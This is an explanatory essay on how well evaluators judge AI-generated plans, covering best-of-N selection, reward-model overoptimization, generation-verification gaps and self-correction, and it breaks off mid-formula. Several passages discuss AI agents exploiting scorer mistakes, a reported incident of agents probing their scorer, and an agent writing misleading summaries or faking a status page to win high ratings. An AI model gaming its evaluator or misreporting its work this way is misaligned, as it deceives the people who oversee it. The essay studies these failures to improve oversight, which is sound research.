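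Feedback from reality can make up for an evaluator's limited understanding. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, explains the role of this feedback by dividing progress into three parts. People generate ideas, select the better ones, and accumulate them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Evolution does the same with genetic variations. Evaluation is the selecting part. Byrnes says people can do it by experiment, judging an idea by new evidence from outside, or by discernment, judging whether the idea is plausible, consistent and in keeping with what is already known.

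Evolution selects by experiment alone and needs an enormous number of trials. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Mathematicians can make progress using discernment. Byrnes writes that if a group of them were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. Mathematicians developed their subject long before there were proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs step by step.

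Byrnes imagines a cynic who replies that fields without reliable feedback, such as moral philosophy and economics, are exactly the ones that make no progress. He thinks this is partly true but goes much too far. Deciding which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean takes discernment, and he argues that in any science some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This is a good argument that discernment matters, but a supervisor can't use it to decide whose discernment to trust, since the researchers who were wrong usually found their own ideas plausible too.

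An AI system with good discernment could also judge its own work, learn from the better results and continue without waiting for a person. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public models could already judge ideas to some extent, but that their judgements did not accumulate. A model might recognize a mistake during a conversation but still hold the mistaken belief afterwards. A system that did all three things well could go far beyond existing human knowledge, and people might then be unable to judge what it produced. Better evaluators would therefore help people supervise AI systems, but could also help those systems advance beyond what people can supervise.

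### Four kinds of work compared

| Kind of work | Is there a clear standard? | Are flaws visible? | Could the proposer mislead? | Does reality give feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem formally | Yes, a proof assistant rejects any invalid step | Hardly, except by proving a different theorem from the one people wanted | It needs none |
| Software | Partly, since tests cover only some of what users want | Crashes are, but security holes often aren't | Yes, by hiding harmful code that passes the tests | Quickly, if it is safe to run the code |
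| Business plans | Partly, since profit is clear but the right time to measure it isn't | Some are, but bad assumptions about customers may not be | Yes, especially if the proposer wants investment | Slowly, and luck affects the result |
| Alignment proposals | Researchers disagree about what counts as progress | Some may appear only in more capable systems | Yes, if a misaligned AI system writes them | Partly, from weaker systems, but a failure in a powerful one may be irreversible |

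Formal mathematics is the best case for easy evaluation, but an unusual one. The proof assistant does nearly all the checking, so a person can rely on a proof they could not follow. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which takes understanding but is much less work than checking a long proof.

How hard software is to evaluate depends largely on whether the evaluator can safely run it. Running a spreadsheet program for a week will show most of the faults its users care about. But if a supervisor suspects that a program will attack the computer it runs on, they have to read its code before running it. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

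The market tests business plans, but the result may not show why a plan succeeded or failed. Wentworth imagines a company whose product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. Even after the product fails, one worker can't tell whether his part caused the failure, because finding the broken part would be a large and expensive project. An investor who backed a failed company may be equally unsure whether the plan or the execution was bad.

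Some alignment proposals are much easier to judge than others. A proposal to make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests has a fairly clear standard, and developers can try it and count the refusals. If a proposal is meant to keep a system under control after it becomes more capable than its supervisors, developers can try it on weaker systems, but a stronger one might behave differently, and waiting to find out could be disastrous. Leike thinks researchers can still make progress by improving imperfect measures and replacing them when they stop working. His argument is more convincing for the chatbot than for the stronger system, where developers may get no chance to replace a failed measure.

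## Choosing plans with an imperfect evaluator

Planner can write a hundred schedules for the hospital's move almost as easily as one. The hospital could use best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N plans and an evaluator picks the one it scores highest. Whether this helps the hospital depends on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes and whether the generator searches for them.

### The best of 100 plans

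Suppose a plan's true value V and its score S both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ. Then

V = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is the part of the value that the score misses. It has an average of 0 and is independent of S. The evaluator chooses by score alone, so Z still averages 0 for the chosen plan, and

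expected value of the chosen plan = ρ × expected highest score among N plans

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. An evaluator with ρ = 0.9 therefore picks a plan about 2.26 standard deviations above average, and one with ρ = 0.5 picks a plan about 1.25 above. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves the formula and checks it by simulation. With N = 4,096, an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect evaluator's gain.

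This case is benign because the expected highest score keeps rising with N, so more plans help whenever ρ is above zero. A weak evaluator mostly wastes effort. By the formula, an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 plans to match a perfect evaluator with four.

The chosen plan also tends to be worth less than its score. If each score is the true value plus an independent error, ρ = 0.5 means that the errors have three times the variance of the true values. The best-scoring of 100 plans would then score about 5 but be worth only 1.25. The hospital would be wrong to expect a 5, but it would still do better than with a plan chosen at random. This result is less reassuring when plans could end in disaster, because the calculation assumes a normal distribution, in which extremely bad plans are very rare.

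### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the evaluator scores 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining plan contains something unrelated to its quality, such as an odd phrase, that makes the evaluator add a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. The table shows the approximate true value of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above average.

| Number of plans | Perfect evaluator | Normal errors, ρ = 0.5 | Rare, huge errors |
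|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 4,096 | 3.63 | 1.81 | 0.06 |

With 100 plans there is a 90% chance that none contains the phrase, so the evaluator does nearly as well as a perfect one. The hospital would have been better off asking for fewer than 4,096 plans, because with that many at least one almost certainly contains the phrase and wins whatever its quality.

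The example imitates a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have heavy enough tails compared with the true values, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans. Expected true value keeps growing if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit.

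Heavy tails can do more damage when developers train the generator on the scores. Developers often penalize a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but a model can gain 10 points on average by giving one answer in 100,000 that scores a million points, while otherwise hardly changing. Best-of-N selection can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, which limits this effect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

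Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails may not be the main problem with these evaluators. But they suspect that real errors are not independent of true value.

When an evaluator's errors depend on a plan's faults, picking the plan it scores highest can be worse than choosing at random. An evaluator that favors short schedules may give a high score to one that skips the backup, because skipping it saves two hours. The more schedules it scores, the more likely it is that one of them is short for a bad reason. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that gives every plan ten points too many does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

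### Optimizing against a learned evaluator

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far selection can go before it makes the answers worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

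The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α reflects the early benefit, and β reflects the growing harm. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers fitted the formula with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They also noted that independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because true reward would then always rise with the score.

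That study used GPT-3-generation models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained against a written marking scheme for medical answers peaked at 31.2% on a separate test after about 240 training steps. Its score on that test then fell while its score on the marking scheme kept rising to 72%.

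The decline can be steep. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training while its answers included more citations and legal jargon. An improving average can also hide damage. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots succeeded more often overall as training went on, but one specific kind of failure became more common.

More data about people's preferences raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only 41%. A plain logarithm fitted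 some of the results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

An imperfect evaluator's choices do not always get worse as the number of candidates grows. Reddy and Karmakar had evaluators choose among short computer programs, and found each program's true score by running it. When the candidates came from a small set of possible programs, a crude learned evaluator did best with about 512 candidates and much worse with 2,048. When they came from a far larger set, the quality of its choices levelled off, while a stronger evaluator's choices were still improving at 4,096.

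The correlation also poorly predicted how well an evaluator would choose. One evaluator with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect evaluator would have, while a language model judging code had a correlation of about 0.12 and achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Selection depends on an evaluator's accuracy among the few plans that score highest, which a correlation over all plans may not reflect.

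### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

A generator that adapts to an evaluator's scores can find the evaluator's mistakes much faster than best-of-N selection, which finds them only by chance. Reddy and Karmakar tested a search that repeatedly made 16 small changes to a program and kept the highest-scoring version. When the score came from running the program, the search reached a true score of 0.87 out of 1. When the score came from a fixed learned evaluator, the search reached the evaluator's maximum score within about 15 steps, but the true score stalled at 0.18.

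The researchers ran some of the programs the search had found and retrained the evaluator on the results, which raised the true score to 0.30. In a larger repeat, retraining removed most of the overrating but did not always improve the programs. Retraining also requires measuring how good a plan really is, which is easy for a short program but may be impossible for a plan that is too risky to try.

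A more capable agent may look for the evaluator's mistakes without being told to. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the agents in the July 2026 incident seemed mainly concerned with learning how their scorer worked.

An evaluator that is good enough for a weak generator may therefore fail with a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this. It considers a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes, and defines a catastrophe as a result well below what people would have had if the agent had acted with no knowledge. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding catastrophe with such an agent would require the score to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want.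 Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

Their conclusion depends on an agent that pursues the score without restraint in a world where most outcomes are nearly worthless. Gao and colleagues found little sign of the effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model did not exploit the reward model more. Neither was close to the kind of agent the theory describes, so the experiment doesn't refute it.

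### Agents that aim for a high rating

Some alignment researchers argue that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to have its plans rated highly. Suppose the hospital's agent is designed to get the highest possible rating from the manager for its schedule. If a misleading summary would raise the rating more than a safer schedule would, the agent has a reason to write the misleading summary. It may understand that the hospital wants its records intact, but its aim is still a high rating. A cleverer manager would be harder to fool, but fooling her would still raise the agent's rating.

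The alternative is an agent that wants the records to arrive intact. It might still rate several schedules and choose the best, but it would use the ratings to find a good schedule, so a mistake in them would be bad for it too. The argument is about what the agent wants after training. Developers can use ratings to train an agent without making it want high ratings, just as a child can learn honesty from praise and stay honest when nobody is praising them.

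Critics reply that developers still have to give the agent the right aim, which also depends on somebody's judgement. Suppose developers reward the agent whenever a status page shows that all the records have moved. The agent may learn to aim for that display, and a capable agent could then make the page show success while the records are lost. The evaluator's mistake would then be part of the agent's aim. Considering only two or three plans wouldn't necessarily help, because the process that produced them may have the same fault.

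The critics also argue that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the particular agent it evaluates can't exploit its mistakes, and that it could examine the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan. Supporters of the original argument doubt this is achievable. In 2022, one of them was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against an equally intelligent planner.

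The two sides disagree most about how much harm a small error does. Supporters think an agent with slightly wrong values would usually still act well, much as people with imperfect values can love their families. But they think one overrated plan could be disastrous if an agent is searching for it. Critics think a capable agent would push a slightly wrong value to extremes too.

The supporters are right that aiming for high ratings gives an agent an unnecessary reason to deceive. But the critics show that agents without this aim still need good evaluators. Much of that need moves to training, where mistakes may be easier to correct if someone notices them.

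### Systems that only propose plans

One suggested safeguard is to let an AI system write plans but never carry them out. The objection is that people will carry them out. Planner never touched the hospital's servers, but its schedule would have wiped the only backup if people had followed it. Showing someone a plan is also an action, since it can change what they believe and do.

Defenders of the idea distinguish between scoring a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out and scoring it by what would happen if the system showed it to people. Only the second method gives the system an incentive to write something manipulative. For example, if a navigation program scores routes only by their length, flattering the driver would not improve a route's score.

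Critics answer that this difference won't last. People will object to plans they dislike and adjust the system until it produces plans they accept, so in effect the system will be selected for getting its plans past people. Defenders respond that such selection requires a part that learns from people's reactions, which a simple search lacks.

The defenders are right about a simple search, but developers commonly train language models on people's preferences, so the critics' concern applies to many of the systems people use. Even a search that isn't optimized to persuade anyone can return a dangerous plan, because it may score the plan wrongly or ignore side effects that people care about.

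Keeping the system from acting lets people reject its plans, which helps if they have time to read a plan and can recognize a bad one. But it also makes them the final evaluator, and a person who approves whichever of 4,000 plans looks best can make the same kind of mistake as a reward model.

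## How well language models judge compared with how well they generate

In best-of-N selection, the same language model can write all the candidate answers and choose between them. If it judges well enough, its answers improve without outside help, and its developers can train it further on the answers it preferred. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from this kind of filtering the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and an evaluator g,

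gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is the average quality of the answers, usually the share that are correct. When f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model tends to prefer its right answers. The gap is zero if its preferences have nothing to do with correctness, and negative if it tends to prefer its wrong answers. Despite the name, the gap is not a model's score at judging minus its score at generating.

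To measure it, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model score each answer once. They then discarded the answers that scored below a threshold and compared the share of correct answers before and after. They tried several ways of scoring. In single-word scoring, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In two other methods, the model wrote a short justification and then gave either a verdict or a mark out of ten. In another, it compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

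### Two skills in one number

Suppose a generator answers 40% of questions correctly, and its evaluator accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, which is 24 percentage points higher than the generator's accuracy without the evaluator.

If the same evaluator judges a generator that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are 96% right and the gap is only 6 points. The gap is smaller because there are fewer errors to remove, not because the evaluator is worse.

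In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones,

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which measures the share of errors that filtering removed. They divide the gap on each question by the room for improvement, 1 − p, and average the results. This helps when comparing strong generators, but it doesn't isolate the evaluator's skill either. The table uses the same evaluator throughout.

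| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points | 14% |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | 62% |

Two different evaluators can also produce the same gap. One that accepts only 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would still raise the generator's accuracy from 40% to 64%, but the generator would need about 20 attempts per accepted answer instead of two.

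An evaluator can do more harm by approving a bad answer than by rejecting a good one. If it rejects a good schedule for a hospital's move, somebody has to write another, but if it approves one that wipes the backup, the hospital loses its records. Tests of evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, along with the generator's accuracy.

### Base models from 2024

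Song and colleagues studied base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as assistants. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the smallest models judged their own answers poorly. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters got 11% of its answers right, and filtering changed that by between −3.7 and +0.4 points, depending on the scoring method. Song and colleagues report much the same for two other small models, but the detailed results are less clear, as one of these models gained up to 4.6 points with single-word scoring.

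The scoring method also mattered for larger models. When a 14-billion-parameter model kept the top fifth of its answers by single-word score, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points. When it wrote a justification before giving a verdict, filtering raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. A negative gap may therefore be a failure of elicitation, because the same model can judge better when asked differently. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods alone, and 3.7 points when it kept only the answers that passed all three.

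With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to pretrain the model, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The Qwen-2 models showed this pattern when they scored their own answers out of ten.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
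| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The relative gap can rise when only the generator improves. By the formula above, if the acceptance rates had stayed as they were for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relative gap would have reached roughly 16% at the largest model's accuracy. The increase from 10.0% to 14.3% is therefore weak evidence that larger models are better judges.

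Song and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the generator and evaluator separately. When they kept the generator the same, a larger evaluator produced a larger gap, so the larger models did judge better. The gap shrank when they kept the evaluator the same and used a larger generator. They think this is because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect, though having fewer errors to remove would also shrink the gap.

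The scaling result may not apply to the chat models people use. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with chat versions of three model families, only one family showed the trend, and it had just three models.

Song and colleagues' sudoku experiment shows how far a model's judgement can differ from what complexity theory suggests. Large sudoku puzzles are a standard example of problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, and the researchers used 288 small ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised this to 25.8%. But most models gained almost nothing or did worse. A few lines of code can check a sudoku grid, but a language model must go through every row, column and square without making a mistake. The researchers suspect that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone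 checking a sudoku.

A model that judges its own answers can also learn from the ones it prefers. Byrnes imagined this as part of how systems might advance beyond human knowledge. In Song and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the process stopped working after two or three rounds of training on filtered answers, when the gap between judging and generating was close to zero. The models' answers also became less varied, probably because the evaluator had approved some wrong answers and training then reinforced them. Variety did not fall when the researchers filtered with the true answers instead.

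### Newer models and other models' answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks. Some of the models had extra training to reason at length before answering. They measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy, as in the worked example. They also reported the two acceptance rates.

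The newest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They helped a little more when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and most when they judged answers from other families. The small gain from self-judgement seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain more from it, but Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models. Lu and colleagues' own results for older families also showed some gain.

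Newer models may already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate check afterwards may therefore find little new. Such phrases are only a rough sign of checking, since a model can write "let me check" and then repeat its mistake.

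More worryingly, models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. Part of the difference may instead arise because a strong model probably gets only the harder questions wrong, and any evaluator would find those mistakes difficult to spot.

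Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately on average, which fits the idea that judging depends partly on general ability. But a better model is not necessarily a better judge of its own work, so if a strong model writes a hospital's schedule, the hospital should have a model from a different family check it.

Evaluators also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that mainly required knowledge. Someone can check a sum by redoing it, but they can check the name of a country's capital only if they know it or look it up.

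### Recognizing facts before recalling them

Song and colleagues found the same weakness with facts. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, filtering never raised a model's accuracy by more than 0.8 points. They concluded that a model either has the relevant knowledge or doesn't, and that judging an answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model's ability to judge a fact can differ from its ability to generate it, even when the fact is simple. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight small models on sentences that stated them. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to supply the missing answer and to judge true and false versions of the fact.

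With little exposure to the invented facts, the models could neither recognize nor recall them. With more exposure they could recognize the facts but not recall them, and with enough, most could do both. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models were better at both generating and judging answers about recent events and events with more coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two friends disagreed about a score, one of them was right, and they asked GPT-5.4 about each claim, it would accept only the right claim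 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both claims or neither.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's models showed no gap because they had seen the facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognized them. This can't be the whole explanation, because those models answered only about 6% to 46% of the questions correctly.

The two studies also measured different things, since Davidson and colleagues supplied the statements to judge and Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. Filtering helps only if a model gives different answers to the same question. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, filtering can't produce a right one, even if the model recognizes the mistake. This may happen more often when a model recalls facts than when it does arithmetic, where it can get a sum wrong on one attempt and right on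 the next.

Song and colleagues also used only single-word scoring for the factual questions, the method that had made some models worse at arithmetic. Filtering this way did not help the models answer factual questions, but they may still have been able to tell true statements from false ones.

Comparing judging with generating can also make judging look better than it is, because random guessing is right half the time on true-or-false questions. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, recalled almost none of the real-world facts and judged 39% of the statements correctly. This gives a gap of 39 points in favour of judging, although random guessing would have scored higher. Davidson and colleagues therefore also use a corrected score that subtracts what a model could achieve by always giving the more likely verdict.

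The results also show why the acceptance rates for true and false statements should be kept separate, since overall accuracy can improve while a model accepts more falsehoods. When GPT-5.4 mini had more time to reason, its overall accuracy at judging rose from 63% to 67%. This was because its acceptance of true statements rose more (from 71% to 91%) than its acceptance of false ones (from 46% to 57%).

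The researchers also changed an invented fact and trained the small models on the new version. The models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Similarly, after the hospital moves its backup, a model might correctly name the new server and still approve a schedule that relies on the old one.

### Producing what one cannot judge

In other work, models seemed better at producing text than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models learn to imitate expert work without acquiring the understanding that a person would need to produce it. It predicts that when a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand it much better. A model could therefore gain from its own judgement, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, and still judge much worse than a person who writes equally well.

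The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as writing summaries and continuing conversations. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at producing a response but worse at picking the correct one from a set of options. The models were also easier to mislead than people. When choosing between summaries, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they had subtle faults. People did about equally well in both cases.

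GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then claimed they had sketched only one. The paper did not test people in the same way, but assumed they could answer simple questions about what they had written.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern. A generator can write any acceptable summary, but an evaluator has to handle whatever faults appear in the summaries it is given, much as it is easier to write a program that halts than to judge whether any given program will. The models' writing scores also depended on crowd workers, who often preferred GPT-4's responses because they were longer and more elegant. If the workers missed faults in fluent text, the scores overstated the quality of the models' writing.

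These figures come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how well current models judge. Still, they show that a model's ability to write well is not enough evidence that it can judge the same kind of writing.

### Judging plans with many steps

Most of these experiments used short answers. Plans are harder to judge because one bad step can ruin a plan, and a step that looks sensible on its own may be wrong because of an earlier step.

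In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), four language models looked for errors in plans for household tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 flagged an error, it was right 98% to 100% of the time, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found more of the errors but also wrongly flagged more valid steps.

DeepSeek-R1's usefulness as an evaluator would depend on the decision being made. Suppose a plan has three errors and the evaluator has an independent 65% chance of finding each. It has a 96% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to send the plan back, but only a 27% chance of finding all three. If the plan has one fatal error, as Planner's schedule did, the evaluator will miss it about a third of the time, and when it does find the error, somebody still has to repair it.

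Evaluators did better in a narrower setting. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared a model's judgements of plans for answering business questions with people's judgements. It used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's positive judgements that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The model scored 0.92 at grading whole plans and 0.84 at identifying problems with individual steps. Its lowest score on individual steps, 0.75, was for recognizing that a step needed no change.

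It may be easier to judge a plan after someone has carried it out, because the results are visible. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), researchers checked a model's judgements of what AI systems had done on websites, and agreed with 41 of 50 judgements of individual steps and 43 of 50 final verdicts. With so few cases, the true rates of agreement could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. An evaluator that judges results can catch a failed booking, but it acts too late to stop an AI system from wiping a server's data.

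Developers may also use a weaker model to judge a stronger one's plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) had GPT-5-mini judge each of GPT-5.4's plans three times to see how uncertain its verdicts were. The paper warns that an evaluator that can't solve a task may not recognize a correct solution. Repeating the judgement doesn't remove this risk, because an evaluator can make the same mistake every time. Answer keys aren't always reliable either. The paper found that one planning benchmark counted a day of travel as a day spent in both places, so an evaluator that applied a more natural rule could have its correct verdicts marked wrong.

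These figures show that models can find many errors in plans, but not that models judge plans better than they write them. None of the figures measures a generation-verification gap, which would require comparing a model's plans before and after the model filtered them by its own judgement.

Models also have trouble judging whether a planning problem can be solved at all. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning problems, some of them impossible. The models rarely recognized the impossible ones, even when warned that there might be some, and wasted effort trying to solve them. They also often acted without checking the current situation, even when they could. The paper recommends using a separate program to block any action whose preconditions are not met, which works if someone has written those preconditions down. For the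 hospital's move, such a program could block the wiping of a server until there was a second copy of the backup.

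## Noticing and repairing one's own errors

Planner would have saved the hospital's records if it had reread its schedule, noticed that hour six wiped the only backup, and added a step to copy the backup first. To correct itself, a system has to suspect an error, locate it, repair it, and leave the correct parts alone. Suspecting and locating an error are evaluation. Repairing it is mostly generation, because the system has to write something new. Leaving the correct parts alone also requires evaluation, because the system has to judge whether its revision is better than the original.

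A system can be good at one step and bad at another. Tyen and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that models could repair a reasoning error when told where it was but could not find it themselves. A system can also correct errors it hasn't detected. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its arithmetic errors but corrected 61% after repeated reflection. It may have solved some problems again without deciding that its first answer was wrong.

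The strongest of the three models in that paper corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. But this model made only 30 errors, so 17% is only about five corrections.

### Reflection and outside feedback

Outside feedback can spare a model some of the steps in correcting an error. If a program fails a test, the model doesn't have to notice the error itself, and an error message with a line number helps the model locate it. A passed test is a reason to leave the program alone. In intrinsic self-correction, the researchers' term for correction by reflection alone, the model gets no new information and has to do every step itself.

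In 2023 it was unclear whether models could notice and repair their own errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that no earlier work had shown models correcting themselves successfully with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction. Another 2024 paper took the opposite position in its title, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*.

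Part of the disagreement was about what counts as reflection alone. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note that some reported gains depended on the answer key. If researchers ask a model to try again only when its answer is wrong, it never has the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect of a revision. If a model's first answers are right with probability A, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones, then

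change in accuracy = (1 − A)r − Ah

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, initially answered 17.4% of school arithmetic problems correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, which raised the model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89% of yes-or-no questions about a passage correctly. Revision also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because far more of its answers were right to begin with.

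Repeated revision would not necessarily improve accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes work by Liu and Meng that models each revision as a possible move between a right and a wrong answer. If the chance of correcting a wrong answer (r) and the chance of spoiling a right one (h) stay the same each time, accuracy approaches r/(r + h) wherever it starts. For the larger Llama, that limit is 87%, slightly below its accuracy before any revision.

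Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks and found that having models revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-benchmark combinations. In a separate comparison of prompts, telling models more forcefully to change their answers spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so the results are better evidence of the risk of revision than of which model revises best.

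Reflection helps most when answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%.

The same model did much worse on very hard, expert-level multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it changed about three-quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

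### Self-Correction Bench

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognize the error or because it doesn't look for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues, or in a user's message, to which it replies. For example, one model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same error was inserted into its own answer, it stopped there without correcting it.

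Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer in each version and defines

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

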